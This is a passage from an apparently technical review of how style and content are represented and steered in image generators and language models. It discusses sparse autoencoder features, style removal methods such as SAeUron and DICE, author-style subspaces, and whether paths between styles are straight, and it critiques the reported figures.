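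Surkov and colleagues compared the blocks by counting how many of the selected features came from each. The up.0.1 block supplied the most features for edits to colour, material, background and style, while up.0.0 supplied the most for the other edits. A background is usually content, so up.0.1 does not carry only style. The count is an imperfect measure of importance because it included few features from down.2.1, even though adding that block's features by hand changed pictures strongly. Transferring features from one block at a time would compare the blocks more directly.

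Some features in up.0.1 behave like style directions. Amplifying one shifted colours towards orange, while subtracting it shifted them towards blue. Another similarly controlled light and shadow. When Surkov and colleagues changed such a feature in one part of a picture, most of the rest stayed the same. The features also worked without further training in the original SDXL, which uses many denoising steps.

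### Removing styles with SAeUron

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to stop an image generator from producing chosen styles. They trained one autoencoder for styles at block up.1.2 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another for objects at up.1.1, because these blocks worked best in their experiments. For each style, they selected features that made up a much larger share of the activity in pictures with that style than in other pictures.

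When a selected feature is more active than its average over the whole dataset, SAeUron multiplies its coefficient by −m, where m is the feature's average in pictures with the style. If m is 2, a coefficient of 3 becomes −6. This steers the model away from the style rather than just switching the feature off.

The UnlearnCanvas benchmark tests removal with 50 styles and 20 objects. Its classifiers check whether the unwanted style is gone and whether other styles and the objects are still recognisable. SalUn changes the generator's weights, as do UCE and ESD from the SHIFT tests.

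| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% | 97.85% |
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% | 91.17% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% | 90.57% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% | 68.78% |

The scores for objects are better evidence of separability than SHIFT's style test, which did not check the subject. They are still a rough check, because a classifier can recognise a horse even if its pose has changed. The conditions were also favourable, because the benchmark's generator had extra training on these styles and objects, and the autoencoder for styles learned from the same 50 styles, though from different prompts. SAeUron was less accurate on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training. Removing objects had more side effects than removing styles. After an object was removed, the style remained recognisable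 in only 76.78% of cases.

Cywiński and Deja mapped where the selected features were active and found that those for a brick style responded to the background but not the object. They take this as a sign of precision, but a style normally covers the object too, so these features may capture only part of the style.

The SAeUron paper also tests its method against an attack that searches for extra tokens to bring back a removed concept. SAeUron's scores barely fell, while those of the competing methods fell sharply. This suggests that retraining had often blocked the usual way of requesting a concept without erasing it from the weights. SAeUron also leaves the concept in the weights, but it intercepts the activations after the prompt has taken effect, so rewording the prompt is less likely to get around it.

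Features learned without supervision may not match the concepts people name. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron's training can spread one concept over several features, so removing the concept takes more computation. In *CASL* (2026), He, Xiong and colleagues argue that image features often mix attributes that occur together. They use labelled concepts to find the relevant features after training the autoencoder, but most of their tests are on facial attributes such as smiling and age.

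### Style profiles for artists

Panda, Fein and colleagues (2025), in *LouvreSAE*, define an artist's style as whatever recurs across works with different subjects. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 20,480 features on CLIP embeddings of about five million images, many of them artworks. To build a *style profile*, they keep the features that are active in at least 60% of an artist's reference pictures and average each one's strength over the pictures where it is active. The decoder converts the profile into a single vector, Δ. To restyle a picture with CLIP embedding E, they compute

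E′ = E + aΔ

and pass E′ to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that generates pictures from CLIP embeddings. The same vector applies to every subject, so this is a direct use of style as a direction. The direction is in CLIP, though, and does not reveal which parts of the generator carry style.

With 40 reference pictures per artist, LouvreSAE came closest to the target styles. Its error on Gram matrices was 1.73 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ for the next-best transfer method, InstantStyle, and 16.3 × 10⁻⁵ for B-LoRA. InstantStyle preserved content better than LouvreSAE on two of three measures, including error on the features of a recognition network (22.9 against 35.0). The methods use different generators, so it is hard to attribute these differences to LouvreSAE's dictionary. Comparing the dictionary with a plain difference in means between the CLIP embeddings of an artist's pictures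 and those of other pictures would also be useful.

Panda and colleagues acknowledge that content sometimes leaks into the profiles. For example, Impressionist brushwork mostly appears in landscapes and gardens, so the autoencoder may learn the two together. Requiring a feature to recur across an artist's pictures helps exclude content only if the artist painted varied subjects. Lowering the required share of pictures from 60% to 40% raised the CLIP style score from 0.27 to 0.28, and raising it to 80% lowered the score to 0.24. These results call for some caution because the score measures similarity to a phrase containing the artist's name, which CLIP may associate with the artist's favourite subjects as well as style.

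### Layout early, style late

Style also tends to appear late in generation. Surkov and colleagues cite *ProSpect*, a 2023 study which found that a diffusion model settles the layout first, then the content, and finally the material and style. They see a similar order across the layers of SDXL Turbo, where down.2.1 seems to determine the composition before up.0.1 adds colour and texture. In SDXL, which uses many denoising steps, features from up.0.1 also start to take effect later than those from down.2.1. StyleGAN has a similar division between coarse and fine layers, although it generates a picture in one pass.

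Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) report the same progression from coarse to fine in PixArt in *TIDE*. PixArt's activations change so much as the noise decreases that the researchers gave their sparse autoencoder a separate scale and offset for each step. Surkov and colleagues' features, however, stayed largely the same through most of denoising. A single style vector may therefore work at every step in some generators but not in others.

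This order explains why several methods in earlier sections apply little or no style control in the first steps. Concept Algebra starts with the original prompt, and Wu and Summa's control is weak until the layout has formed. SHIFT's finding that late steering had little effect is consistent with this, because that test removed a subject, Snoopy, rather than a style. Early in the process, noise hides fine texture and only large shapes can form, so brushwork has to come later. The finding that style forms late therefore applies mainly to colour, material and texture, since an artist's characteristic way of arranging a scene would have to form earlier.

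### Style neurons in language models

In a language model, each layer's feed-forward part contains thousands of *neurons*, each of which computes one number. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) looked for neurons tied to a style in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. An earlier method for finding language-specific neurons worked poorly because, when they applied it to texts labelled as Democratic or Republican in style, nearly 95% of the neurons it selected were the same for both.

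Lai and colleagues therefore listed the most active neurons for each of two styles and discarded those on both lists. The remaining neurons were concentrated in the last few layers, especially the final one. To test whether the model uses them, they set the neurons for one style to zero while the model rewrote sentences from a source style into a target style. The table shows how often a classifier found the target style.

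| Rewriting task | No change | Source-style neurons off | Target-style neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Formal to informal | 11.2% | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5% | 80.1% | 65.5% |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 19.4% | 9.3% |

The neurons affect style in the expected direction, but switching off those for the source style helped only slightly and made the text less fluent. Its perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts it) rose by 10% to 21%. The model tended to string together target-style words without forming a natural sentence. Lai and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of slightly earlier layers and adjusting the probability of words that become likely only in the last layers. With both changes, success at turning Shakespeare's English into modern English rose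 from 63.8% to 73.4%.

Neurons close to the output may mainly select words in the chosen style, after earlier layers have determined what kind of text to write. This would fit the finding that steering often works best in the middle layers, since later layers can then adapt the rest of the sentence to the change. Lai and colleagues switched neurons off across all layers at once, so their results cannot separate these roles. Switching the neurons off one layer at a time, then restoring later activations from a run in the target style, could help separate them.

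The examples also show content changing along with style. For "It's hot, open the window", the unmodified model only added "please". The modified model wrote "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is more polite but changes who opens it. The dictionary features for informality in *A Universal Vibe?* are somewhat better evidence for register, because they worked across languages.

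## How many dimensions a style takes up

After choosing a layer, researchers have to decide how many directions to use there. Most of the text experiments used one vector per style at each layer. But an author's style combines habits of vocabulary, syntax and tone, and each of these could have its own direction. In theory, L styles take up at most L − 1 dimensions, but researchers have to find the actual number by experiment.

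A style made of many habits can take up just one dimension. If (0, 2) stands for short sentences and (1, 1) for slang, adding both is the same as adding the single vector (1, 3). One vector is enough to move every text from one fixed style to another if the same change works for all content. A subspace with more than one dimension is needed when the right change varies with the content. It is also useful for adjusting the two habits separately, or for removing a style that looks different in different parts of a picture.

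### One direction for each aspect of an author's style

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat tested whether splitting an author's style into aspects improves steering. Their method, A3S, starts from a sample of the author's writing, such as a set of Reddit posts.

1. For each aspect, a language model rewrites the sample with that aspect reversed and the meaning unchanged. A first-person text becomes third-person, for example. The seven aspects are tone, vocabulary, syntax, perspective, structure, figurative language, and surface features such as capitals and emoji.
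2. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of each text, and subtracting the rewrites' average from the sample's, gives one direction per aspect.
3. A merging rule combines the directions into one vector at each layer, which steers the model as it rewrites new texts.

The rewrites isolated some aspects much better than others. GPT-4.1 scored 200 rewrites for each of six aspects, rating how much all six had changed in each rewrite. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites and 93.5% of the tone rewrites, but in only 50.5% of the figurative language rewrites and 25.5% of the structure rewrites. Reorganising an argument usually changes its sentences and wording too.

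Tran and colleagues then compared the directions for six aspects of style across 15 authors in a small Llama 3.2 model. Every pair pointed broadly the same way. They then removed the first principal component, which they interpret as a shared core of authorship, from each direction. After this, 60% of the pairs had a negative cosine, with perspective and structure tending to oppose syntax and vocabulary. The remainders averaged 63% of the original directions' length, ranging from 36% for tone to 83% for figurative language and structure.

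These figures sound more dramatic than they are. By Pythagoras's theorem, a direction of length 1 with a remainder of 0.63 at right angles to the shared part has a shared part of about 0.78, which is still larger. Removing a shared component also tends to make the remainders point apart. If that component lies along the average of the six directions, the remainders add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way. Six remainders of equal length would then have an average pairwise cosine of −0.2 even if the aspects were unrelated, so the 60% is weak evidence that the aspects conflict.

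Steering gives better evidence that the remainders matter. Tran and colleagues merged them into one vector, added different multiples of it to the shared component, and used Wegmann and colleagues' embedding to measure how well the output matched the author's style. They kept the steering strength at 0.5 throughout.

| Vector used for steering | Style match |
|---|---|
| Remainders alone | −0.166 |
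| Shared component minus remainders | 0.153 |
| Shared component alone | 0.267 |
| Shared component plus remainders | 0.339 |
| Shared component plus 1.5 × remainders | 0.359 |

The remainders must carry some information about the author's style, even though they fail completely without the shared component. Adding them makes the vector longer, which could raise the score by itself. Strength does matter a good deal, since the shared component alone scored only 0.088 at a strength of 0.4. But subtracting the remainders lengthens the vector by about the same amount, and that lowered the match.

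The meaning of the shared component is less clear. As with StyleVector, every direction comes from subtracting machine-written text from human text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the component may partly come from the model that wrote the rewrites, and suggest repeating the analysis with other models. One sample output also suggests that the directions capture more than their labels describe. The final system ended its rewrite of a measured comment about the footballer Wayne Rooney with "no u r soooo wrong lol", even though it leaves out the surface aspect.

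### Whether the aspects beat a single contrast

A3S still adds only one vector at each layer, so its results are about how to find a good direction for an author. They don't show that one direction is too few.

The merging rule gives more weight to an entry that is large compared with the same entry in the other aspects, and to an aspect that agrees with the rest. If an entry is 3 for one aspect and −1 for another, a plain average gives 1. Weighting by relative size alone gives 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2, which is closer to the larger entry.

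On development data, merging figurative language, tone, perspective and structure in this way gave a style match of 0.485, compared with 0.442 for a plain average of the same four. But figurative language and tone together gave 0.483, and figurative language alone gave 0.463. Merging all the aspects lowered the score to 0.388. Figurative language may score so well by itself because the rewrites meant to change it often changed other aspects too.

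The simplest alternative, subtracting one neutral rewrite from the sample as StyleVector does, scored 0.055 on the development data. It did much better on the full Reddit test, where 0.5 means no similarity in either direction. With Llama, it scored 0.552 and A3S scored 0.676, but with Qwen3-4B the scores were 0.655 and 0.678. Splitting the style into aspects therefore made little difference to Qwen's style match, although Qwen's outputs did stay closer to the original meaning.

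Tran and colleagues expected using several aspects to bring a smaller gain for formality, which they treat as a single attribute. With Llama, the gain almost disappeared when the task was to make text formal (0.563 to 0.568), but it was larger than on Reddit when the task was to make text informal (0.457 to 0.772). The gain therefore does not consistently increase with the number of aspects a style seems to have.

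### Finding an artist's subspace from three pictures

Removing a style calls for more coverage than adding one. A user who adds Van Gogh's style needs only one convincing version of it, but a company that wants to block imitations has to catch the swirling skies as well as the palette. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *DICE*, therefore look for a subspace, using three generated pictures:

- the *anchor* A, such as a flower in the style of Van Gogh
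- the *positive* P, which has the same style but different content, such as a road in the style of Van Gogh
- the *negative* N, which has the same content but a different style, such as a flower in the style of Monet.

They record activations for every patch of each picture at an early layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and match each anchor patch to the most similar patch in each of the other two pictures. They then look for a direction u along which the anchor varies together with the positive but not with the negative. This means making the following ratio as large as possible:

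ρ(u) = uᵀ Σ_AP Σ_PA u / uᵀ (Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA) u

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which measures how much pairs of numbers rise and fall together across the patches. Σ_AP compares the anchor's numbers with those of the matched positive patches, and Σ_PA is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Their product favours directions that the two Van Gogh pictures share. Σ_AN and Σ_NA compare the two flowers in the same way, but they are in the denominator, so they penalise shared content. Σ_AA measures how much the anchor varies along u, which prevents a direction from scoring highly just because its numbers are large. The penalty's weight λ is 1.

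The directions that solve this problem satisfy

Σ_AP Σ_PA u = ρ (Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA) u

This is a *generalised eigenvalue problem*. An ordinary eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. Here, two matrices must send u to vectors along the same line, and ρ is the ratio of those vectors' lengths. Zhang and colleagues solve for all such directions and use the r with the largest ρ to span the style subspace.

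For example, suppose each patch has one content number and one style number, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1 in the anchor. The style number has covariance 0.8 with the positive and 0.1 with the negative, while the content number has covariance 0.1 with the positive and 0.8 with the negative. The style direction scores 0.8² / (1 + 0.1²), or about 0.63, and the content direction scores 0.1² / (1 + 0.8²), or about 0.006, so the method picks the style direction.

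The result depends on the choice of pictures. Anything Van Gogh's flower shares with Monet's, including visible brushstrokes, counts as content, and anything it shares with Van Gogh's road counts as style. The size of the activations also matters. Doubling all the activations multiplies Σ_AA by 4 but the products of two covariance matrices by 16, so the content penalty becomes relatively stronger even though λ stays the same.

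Zhang and colleagues remove the style by editing the attention layers, where the network compares each patch's *query* with the *keys* of other patches to determine how much of their *values* to take in. They subtract the style component from the keys and values, which they associate with colour and texture. They also compute a content subspace by swapping the roles of the positive and the negative, and use it to strengthen the queries, which mostly carry layout. The edits are stronger in patches with more of the style.

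The table gives average CLIP similarity over five prompts that name only the style and five that name only the content. ESD-x is a version of ESD, and MACE also changes the generator's weights.

| Method | Similarity to style (lower is better) | Similarity to content (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged generator | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| ESD-x | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| MACE | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| DICE | 28.5 | 28.3 |

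DICE kept the most content by this measure, but ESD-x removed more style with a small loss in the content score. The content score is also hard to interpret, because removing style can raise it even if the road itself changes. The unchanged generator has the lowest content score in the table, probably because a plain road resembles the phrase "a road" more than a Van Gogh road does.

Zhang and colleagues tried subspaces of 8 to 32 dimensions. Some of the artist's texture and colour remained with 8, and spurious textures appeared in the background with 24 or more. They found 12 to 21 dimensions best, but judged this by eye from sample pictures.

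### Removing content and keeping the rest

In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) estimate which directions carry content, remove them, and train a language model to learn authors' styles from what remains.

1. GPT-4o mini rewrites each training passage as a list of neutral statements that keep its names and events.
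2. A LoRA adapter learns to predict these statements. Because they are mostly content, the adapter should respond most strongly to content directions.
3. Singular value decomposition ranks the input directions by how strongly the adapter's weight change responds to them. The first k become the columns of a matrix V.
4. A second adapter trains on the original passages, but each activation x that enters the chosen attention modules first becomes

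x′ = x − V Vᵀ x

In the toy model, where the first number is content and V = (1, 0), this turns the house watercolour (4, 2) into (0, 2), leaving only the style. The removal applies to both the original weights and the new adapter, so neither can use the removed directions at that point.

The first test was to identify which author wrote a passage. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B. "Warm-up" means that the second adapter starts from one already trained on the original passages with their content intact.

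| Method | News, 50 authors | Blogs, 50 authors | Literature, 30 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 8.0% | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.3% | 65.3% | 75.7% |
| EDITORS without warm-up | 66.8% | 62.1% | 73.3% |
| EDITORS with warm-up | 80.4% | 83.8% | 82.3% |

EDITORS with warm-up also beat the baseline in six other models, by 3 to 19 percentage points on average. But the version without warm-up did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three collections, so removing content directions was not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the warm-up's benefit to topical clues, so the highest accuracies do not measure recognition of style alone.

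In the second test, the model wrote about a given subject in an author's style. For example, it had to write in the style of each of 30 literary authors about a stranded group working together to survive. Wang and colleagues left out the warm-up here because it made the model copy more from its training texts. They used six classifiers to assess whether the result sounded like the right author, and two AI models to assess whether it covered the requested subject. The last column uses BLEU, a measure of shared short word sequences.

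| Method | Recognised as the author | Requested content, out of 100 | Overlap with author's training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8% | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| StyleTunedLM, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3% | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1% | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, EDITORS imitated the authors more recognisably, followed the requested subject better and copied less. This is better evidence that style and content separate than the attribution test, because the subject often came from outside the author's usual genre. However, four of the six classifiers were EDITORS models. When StyleDistance was used to judge the outputs, EDITORS still came first, but its recognition rate was only 22.7%.

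Increasing the number of removed directions, k, from 4 to 16 raised the score for requested content from 54.7 to 69.5 and reduced overlap with the training texts from 29.4 to 25.1, but changed style recognition little. Attribution was also most accurate at k = 16. An adapter of rank 16 can supply only 16 directions, so the test could not go higher, and removing more might have worked better still.

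These dimensions carry content. The remaining thousands carry style, but also grammar and whatever content the first adapter missed. Some of the removed directions may carry style too, since the neutral statements are not entirely neutral. In one example, the neutral version keeps a novelist's phrase "developed in a remarkable manner" unchanged. For news, an attribution model could identify the author from the neutral statements alone 52.8% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, though much of this may come from the authors' usual topics.

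### Reusing a subspace for new styles

DICE needs new pictures for each artist. Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead estimate content and style subspaces once, from many subjects and styles, and reuse them. They combined 350 subjects with 10 styles each, drawn from a set of 100, and computed a CLIP embedding z for each picture. Their model is additive:

z = μ + a(c) + b(s) + ε

Here μ is the average embedding, a(c) is the effect of the subject, b(s) is the effect of the style, and ε is the remainder. Fitting alternates between averaging each subject's embeddings after subtracting the current style effects and averaging each style's embeddings after subtracting the current subject effects. Singular value decomposition of the subject effects gives the content subspace. Removing that subspace from the style effects and decomposing what remains gives the style subspace.

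TRACE subtracts 60% of the content-subspace component from the picture a user supplies as a style reference, and 60% of the style component from the picture that supplies the content. A diffusion model then combines the two.

The number of content dimensions removed made a large difference. Le and colleagues tested whether an embedding's ten nearest neighbours shared its style or its subject. Before any removal, the style score was 8.9% and the content score about 41%. Removing 32 content dimensions raised the style score to 15.1% and lowered the content score to 32.4%, while removing 128 brought them to 21.1% and 9.3%. As with EDITORS, the largest number tested worked best.

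Every reported score was identical for 8, 16 and 32 style dimensions, and Le and colleagues conclude that the leading components already capture the main style directions. A simpler explanation is possible, because the formula for cleaning a style reference uses only the content subspace, which the method computes first. If the test scored those cleaned embeddings, the number of style dimensions could not have affected the result, and the experiment doesn't show whether 8 are enough.

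Le and colleagues also tested styles that they had left out when estimating the subspaces. Across six styles and 13 subjects, the CSD style score was 43.3, compared with 43.2 when the data included those styles. Scores for preserving content and avoiding leakage were also nearly unchanged. This shows that the content directions are reusable, because they remove content from an unfamiliar style reference. The test is weaker evidence for a general style subspace, because TRACE applies that subspace only to the content picture. A new style such as origami could therefore lie entirely outside the eight style dimensions without lowering the scores.

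The separation was also incomplete. As the strength of removal rose from zero to 60% and then 100%, leakage from the style reference fell from 34.1 to 21.6 and then 17.6, but the CSD score also fell, from 53.0 to 34.9 and then 26.8. Some of the drop in CSD may reflect the removed subject, since CSD responds to content. The rest suggests that the 128 content dimensions include some style, which is why Le and colleagues settled on partial removal.

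### The best number and the true number

The methods differ in what they count as well as in the numbers they choose.

| Method | What it counts | Numbers tried | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3S | Aspects merged into one vector | 1, 2, 3, 4 and all | 4, with 2 almost equal |
| DICE | Style dimensions for one artist | 8 to 32 | 12 to 21 |
| EDITORS | Content dimensions removed | 4, 8 and 16 | 16, the maximum |
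| TRACE | Style dimensions for 100 styles | 8, 16 and 32 | No difference |
| TRACE | Content dimensions removed | 32 to 128 | 128, the maximum |

The dimension counts from DICE and TRACE are hard to compare directly. DICE uses more dimensions for one artist than TRACE uses for a hundred styles, but DICE works with separate patches, so its subspace has to cover how the style varies within a picture. TRACE uses one embedding for the whole picture and averages each style over many subjects, which removes that variation. The two counts also come from different networks.

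The true dimension of a set of styles at a given layer is the number of independent directions in which they differ once the effects of content have cancelled out. An application can work best with fewer dimensions. Suppose a style consists of three parts at right angles, with sizes 3, 1 and 0.2, and that estimating each from a few examples introduces an error of 0.5. Including the third part adds more error than style, so two dimensions work best. With 100 times as many examples of the same style, the error shrinks to about 0.05 and three dimensions work best.

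The number of directions that works best to remove can also be larger than the number the style occupies. If an artist's style occupies a single direction but the estimate is off by 20 degrees, removing the estimated direction leaves about 34% of the style behind. Removing extra directions may remove some of the remainder, which would make it seem necessary to remove a whole subspace.

A more direct measurement would use the same subjects in every style, as in the pictures that Ma and colleagues made for SCFlow. Researchers could estimate style directions from half of the subjects, then measure how much of the difference between styles each additional direction explains in the other half. Directions that reflect noise or particular subjects would explain almost nothing there. The same procedure with only two styles would test whether one vector is enough. If style and content add, the first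 direction should explain nearly all of the difference. If they multiply, as in Tenenbaum and Freeman's model, it may take more directions to explain the difference, because the change varies between subjects.

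## Whether the path between two styles is straight

Even if adding one vector turns every photograph into a watercolour version of itself, adding half of that vector may not give a weaker watercolour style. The intermediate styles could lie on a curve rather than on the straight line between the endpoints. Finding that the styles span only a few dimensions wouldn't show that the path is straight, because a path can curve within a plane.

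### Detecting a style and passing through it

Suppose a photo of a cat, a faint watercolour of it and a full watercolour have the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The first number rises steadily with the style, so a linear probe can detect the style and put all three pictures in order. But the straight line from the photo to the full watercolour passes through (1, 0), so moving along it never reaches the faint watercolour at (1, 1). An experiment that compares only the two endpoints would not show that the path bends.

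A graded property, like other properties, may be readable from a model's representations but not steerable. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that six language models encode how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. Steering along the direction for evidence strength changed the certainty the models expressed no more than steering along a random direction did.

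### Five levels of one attribute

In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested traversal in FLUX.1. For each attribute, they wrote an ordered series of five prompts that differed only in that attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five pictures from the same noise and recorded what the last of the 19 two-stream blocks adds to each image patch. In an earlier test, removing that block's contribution had removed the attribute from sample pictures.

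They averaged the activations for the first and last levels over 700 starting noises and drew a line between the two averages. They then used other noises to measure how far the intermediate levels lay from this line. Their measure, ρ, is 0 if a level's displacement from the first level lies along the line and 1 if it is at right angles to the line. ρ exceeded 0.4 at every intermediate level and usually 0.7.

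Butt and colleagues conclude that at best 30% of the displacement to an intermediate level lies along the line, but that figure is doubtful. Their measure, ρ, compares the part of the displacement off the line with the whole. They call it a norm, which suggests a ratio of lengths, but they correct it for noise by subtracting energies, which are squared lengths. If ρ compares lengths, a value of 0.7 means that the part along the line has √(1 − 0.49), or about 71%, of the displacement's length. If ρ compares squared lengths, the part along the line has 30% of the squared length, or about 55% of the length. The lower limit they report for ρ is 0.4, which would put even more of the displacement along the line, so 30% is not the best case under either reading. The intermediate levels are still well off the line.

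### A curve in place of a vector

Butt and colleagues' method, KANSteer, fits a curve to all five levels. It treats an activation as

x ≈ b + γ(t)

where b is whatever the five pictures share and γ(t) is the point at position t on the curve. A small network e estimates an activation's position, and a second network turns positions into points, using a separate smooth function for each of the 3,072 numbers. Training makes the difference between two points on the curve match the real difference between activations, for every pair of levels, and penalises positions in the wrong order. To steer by an amount a, KANSteer computes

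x′ = x + γ(e(x) + a) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(t) = c + tw, this reduces to x + aw, which is ordinary steering. Otherwise, the added vector depends on how far along the curve the activation already is.

The table compares the two methods on FLUX.1 [schnell]. FID measures the distance between the steered pictures and pictures generated directly from the prompts for each level.

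| Measure | Fixed vector | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the true displacement (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Displacement left unexplained | 62% | 47% |
| FID (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FID when fitted only to the first three levels | 89.1 | 61.7 |

In sample pictures, the fixed vector left hair straight and then suddenly made it curly, while following the curve produced wavy hair in between. The activation measurements are stronger evidence that the path bends than this sudden change, which later layers could produce even from steady movement along a straight line. The same curves also worked on FLUX.1 [dev] without refitting, lowering FID from 46.7 to 33.8.

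However, bending may not explain the whole improvement. For hair curliness, the best straight line captures about 75% of the variation along KANSteer's own curve. A line that good should match the true displacements fairly well, yet the linear model's cosine for hair was only 0.20, compared with 0.88 for the curve. Part of the gap may come from how Butt and colleagues fitted the linear model. The curve also leaves nearly half of the displacement unexplained.

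Some of the attributes are by nature likely to produce a bent path. The times of day run from blue hour through sunrise and midday to evening and night, so the light brightens and then fades. Another sequence goes from a caterpillar through a chrysalis to a butterfly, and a chrysalis doesn't look like a mixture of the other two. Most of the main results concern hair, age, expression, season and similar attributes. The results show that straight paths can fail in an image generator, but because none of the attributes is an artistic style, they don't show that the path from a photograph to a watercolour bends.

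### Hue as an angle

Colour is closer to style proper, and its geometry is simple enough to map. FLUX generates a compressed picture, which the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) turns into pixels. In *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026), Pach, Bader and colleagues encoded 400 plain coloured images and averaged the patches of each. Three principal components accounted for all the variation. Lightness ran along the first. Hue formed a circle in the plane of the other two, and saturation was the distance from the centre. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports a circle of hues.

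On a hue circle, turning by a fixed angle adds a different vector depending on the starting hue. If red is at (1, 0) and cyan is opposite it at (−1, 0), a 60-degree turn takes red to yellow by adding (−0.5, 0.87), but takes cyan to blue by adding the opposite vector, (0.5, −0.87). The straight line from red to cyan passes through grey at (0, 0), while the circular path passes through yellow and green. Both paths are reasonable, and the right one depends on whether the user wants to keep the colour vivid.

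Colour can change along a straight line in other coordinates. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes a colour subspace shared by many VAEs, with axes for brightness and for opposing colours. In a small VAE with three channels, adding a constant to one channel changed a picture's colour and kept its content. A single direction can therefore make a picture bluer, even though it cannot rotate every hue by 60 degrees.

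Pach and colleagues compared the two kinds of change during generation. One added the same vector to every patch, and the other changed hue, saturation and lightness separately by rotating, scaling and shifting the patches' colour coordinates. The constant vector worked well in the early steps, when the patches have no settled colours, but damaged texture later. The separate changes preserved the relations between patches but had little effect early on. A blend of the two at step 9 of 50 worked best. On prompts that did not mention a colour, it raised the share of objects with the target colour from 9% to 72%, compared with 79% when the prompt named the colour. It also changed the objects' shapes less than prompting did.

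### Weekdays and tone in language models

The clearest examples of curved paths in language models involve concepts with a known order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points along either the curve or a straight line.

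The most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve from Monday to Thursday. Probability jumped between non-neighbouring days along straight lines, and sometimes went to unrelated words. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved paths kept the model's outputs about 2.8 times closer to its ordinary ones than straight lines did. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that produce an ordinary sequence of answers, and the paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line.

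In these tasks, unlike in most tests of style, the answer is a single token that names the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues leave longer outputs and more abstract concepts, such as flattery, to future work. Formality also varies by degree, unlike the days of the week.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested properties closer to style. The method maps activations into a space that includes products of their entries, moves them in a straight line there, and maps the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. The table shows the increase in an AI judge's score (out of 100) for each tone after steering.

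| Tone | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi, straight | Phi, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rude | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excited | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sad | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Straight steering won four of the eight comparisons of tone, curved steering won three, and one was a tie. Curved steering did much better on choices about behaviour, such as whether to seek power, where it raised the probability of the target answer in Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. On artificial data, the two methods performed similarly when curvature was low, and curved steering did better as curvature increased. The mixed results for tone are therefore some evidence that paths between tones bend less, though the tests used two small models and the judge scored only the strength of each tone, not the steps in between.

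Raval and colleagues also argue for curvature by comparing two distances between activations. They divide the length of the shortest path through a learned model of the activations by the length of a straight line in that model's compressed code, and treat ratios that differ from 1 as evidence against linearity. But if the decoder doubles every distance, the ratio is 2 even though the space is flat. Their calculation also lengthens paths through regions where the learned models disagree, so a high ratio could reflect sparse data.

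A path can also bend once and then run straight. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network to steer activations in many small steps. The resulting paths start in a direction shared by all concepts, bend sharply, and then follow a direction specific to the concept. Steering for longer mainly moves the activation further along this second direction. Because the network learned these paths in order to steer, they may not pass through the activations of real intermediate texts.

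### Concepts as regions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, suggest that vision models represent concepts as regions around landmarks. They built a sparse dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2 and found more structure among the features than a set of nearly perpendicular directions would have. On their account, the activation of an image patch is a sum

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

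where each m is a weighted average of a few landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours or fluffy among textures. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Attention produces sums of this kind, because each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds the heads' results.

This hypothesis doesn't imply that paths must bend. Any weighted average of two points in such a region also lies in it, so a straight path from smooth to fluffy stays inside. But once fluffy has a weight of 1, moving further in the same direction leaves the region. Butt and colleagues observed failures halfway between two levels, which the hypothesis therefore explains less well than failures at high steering strength. Fel and colleagues present it as a working hypothesis about DINOv2, which does not generate images.

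### Why both kinds of result can be right

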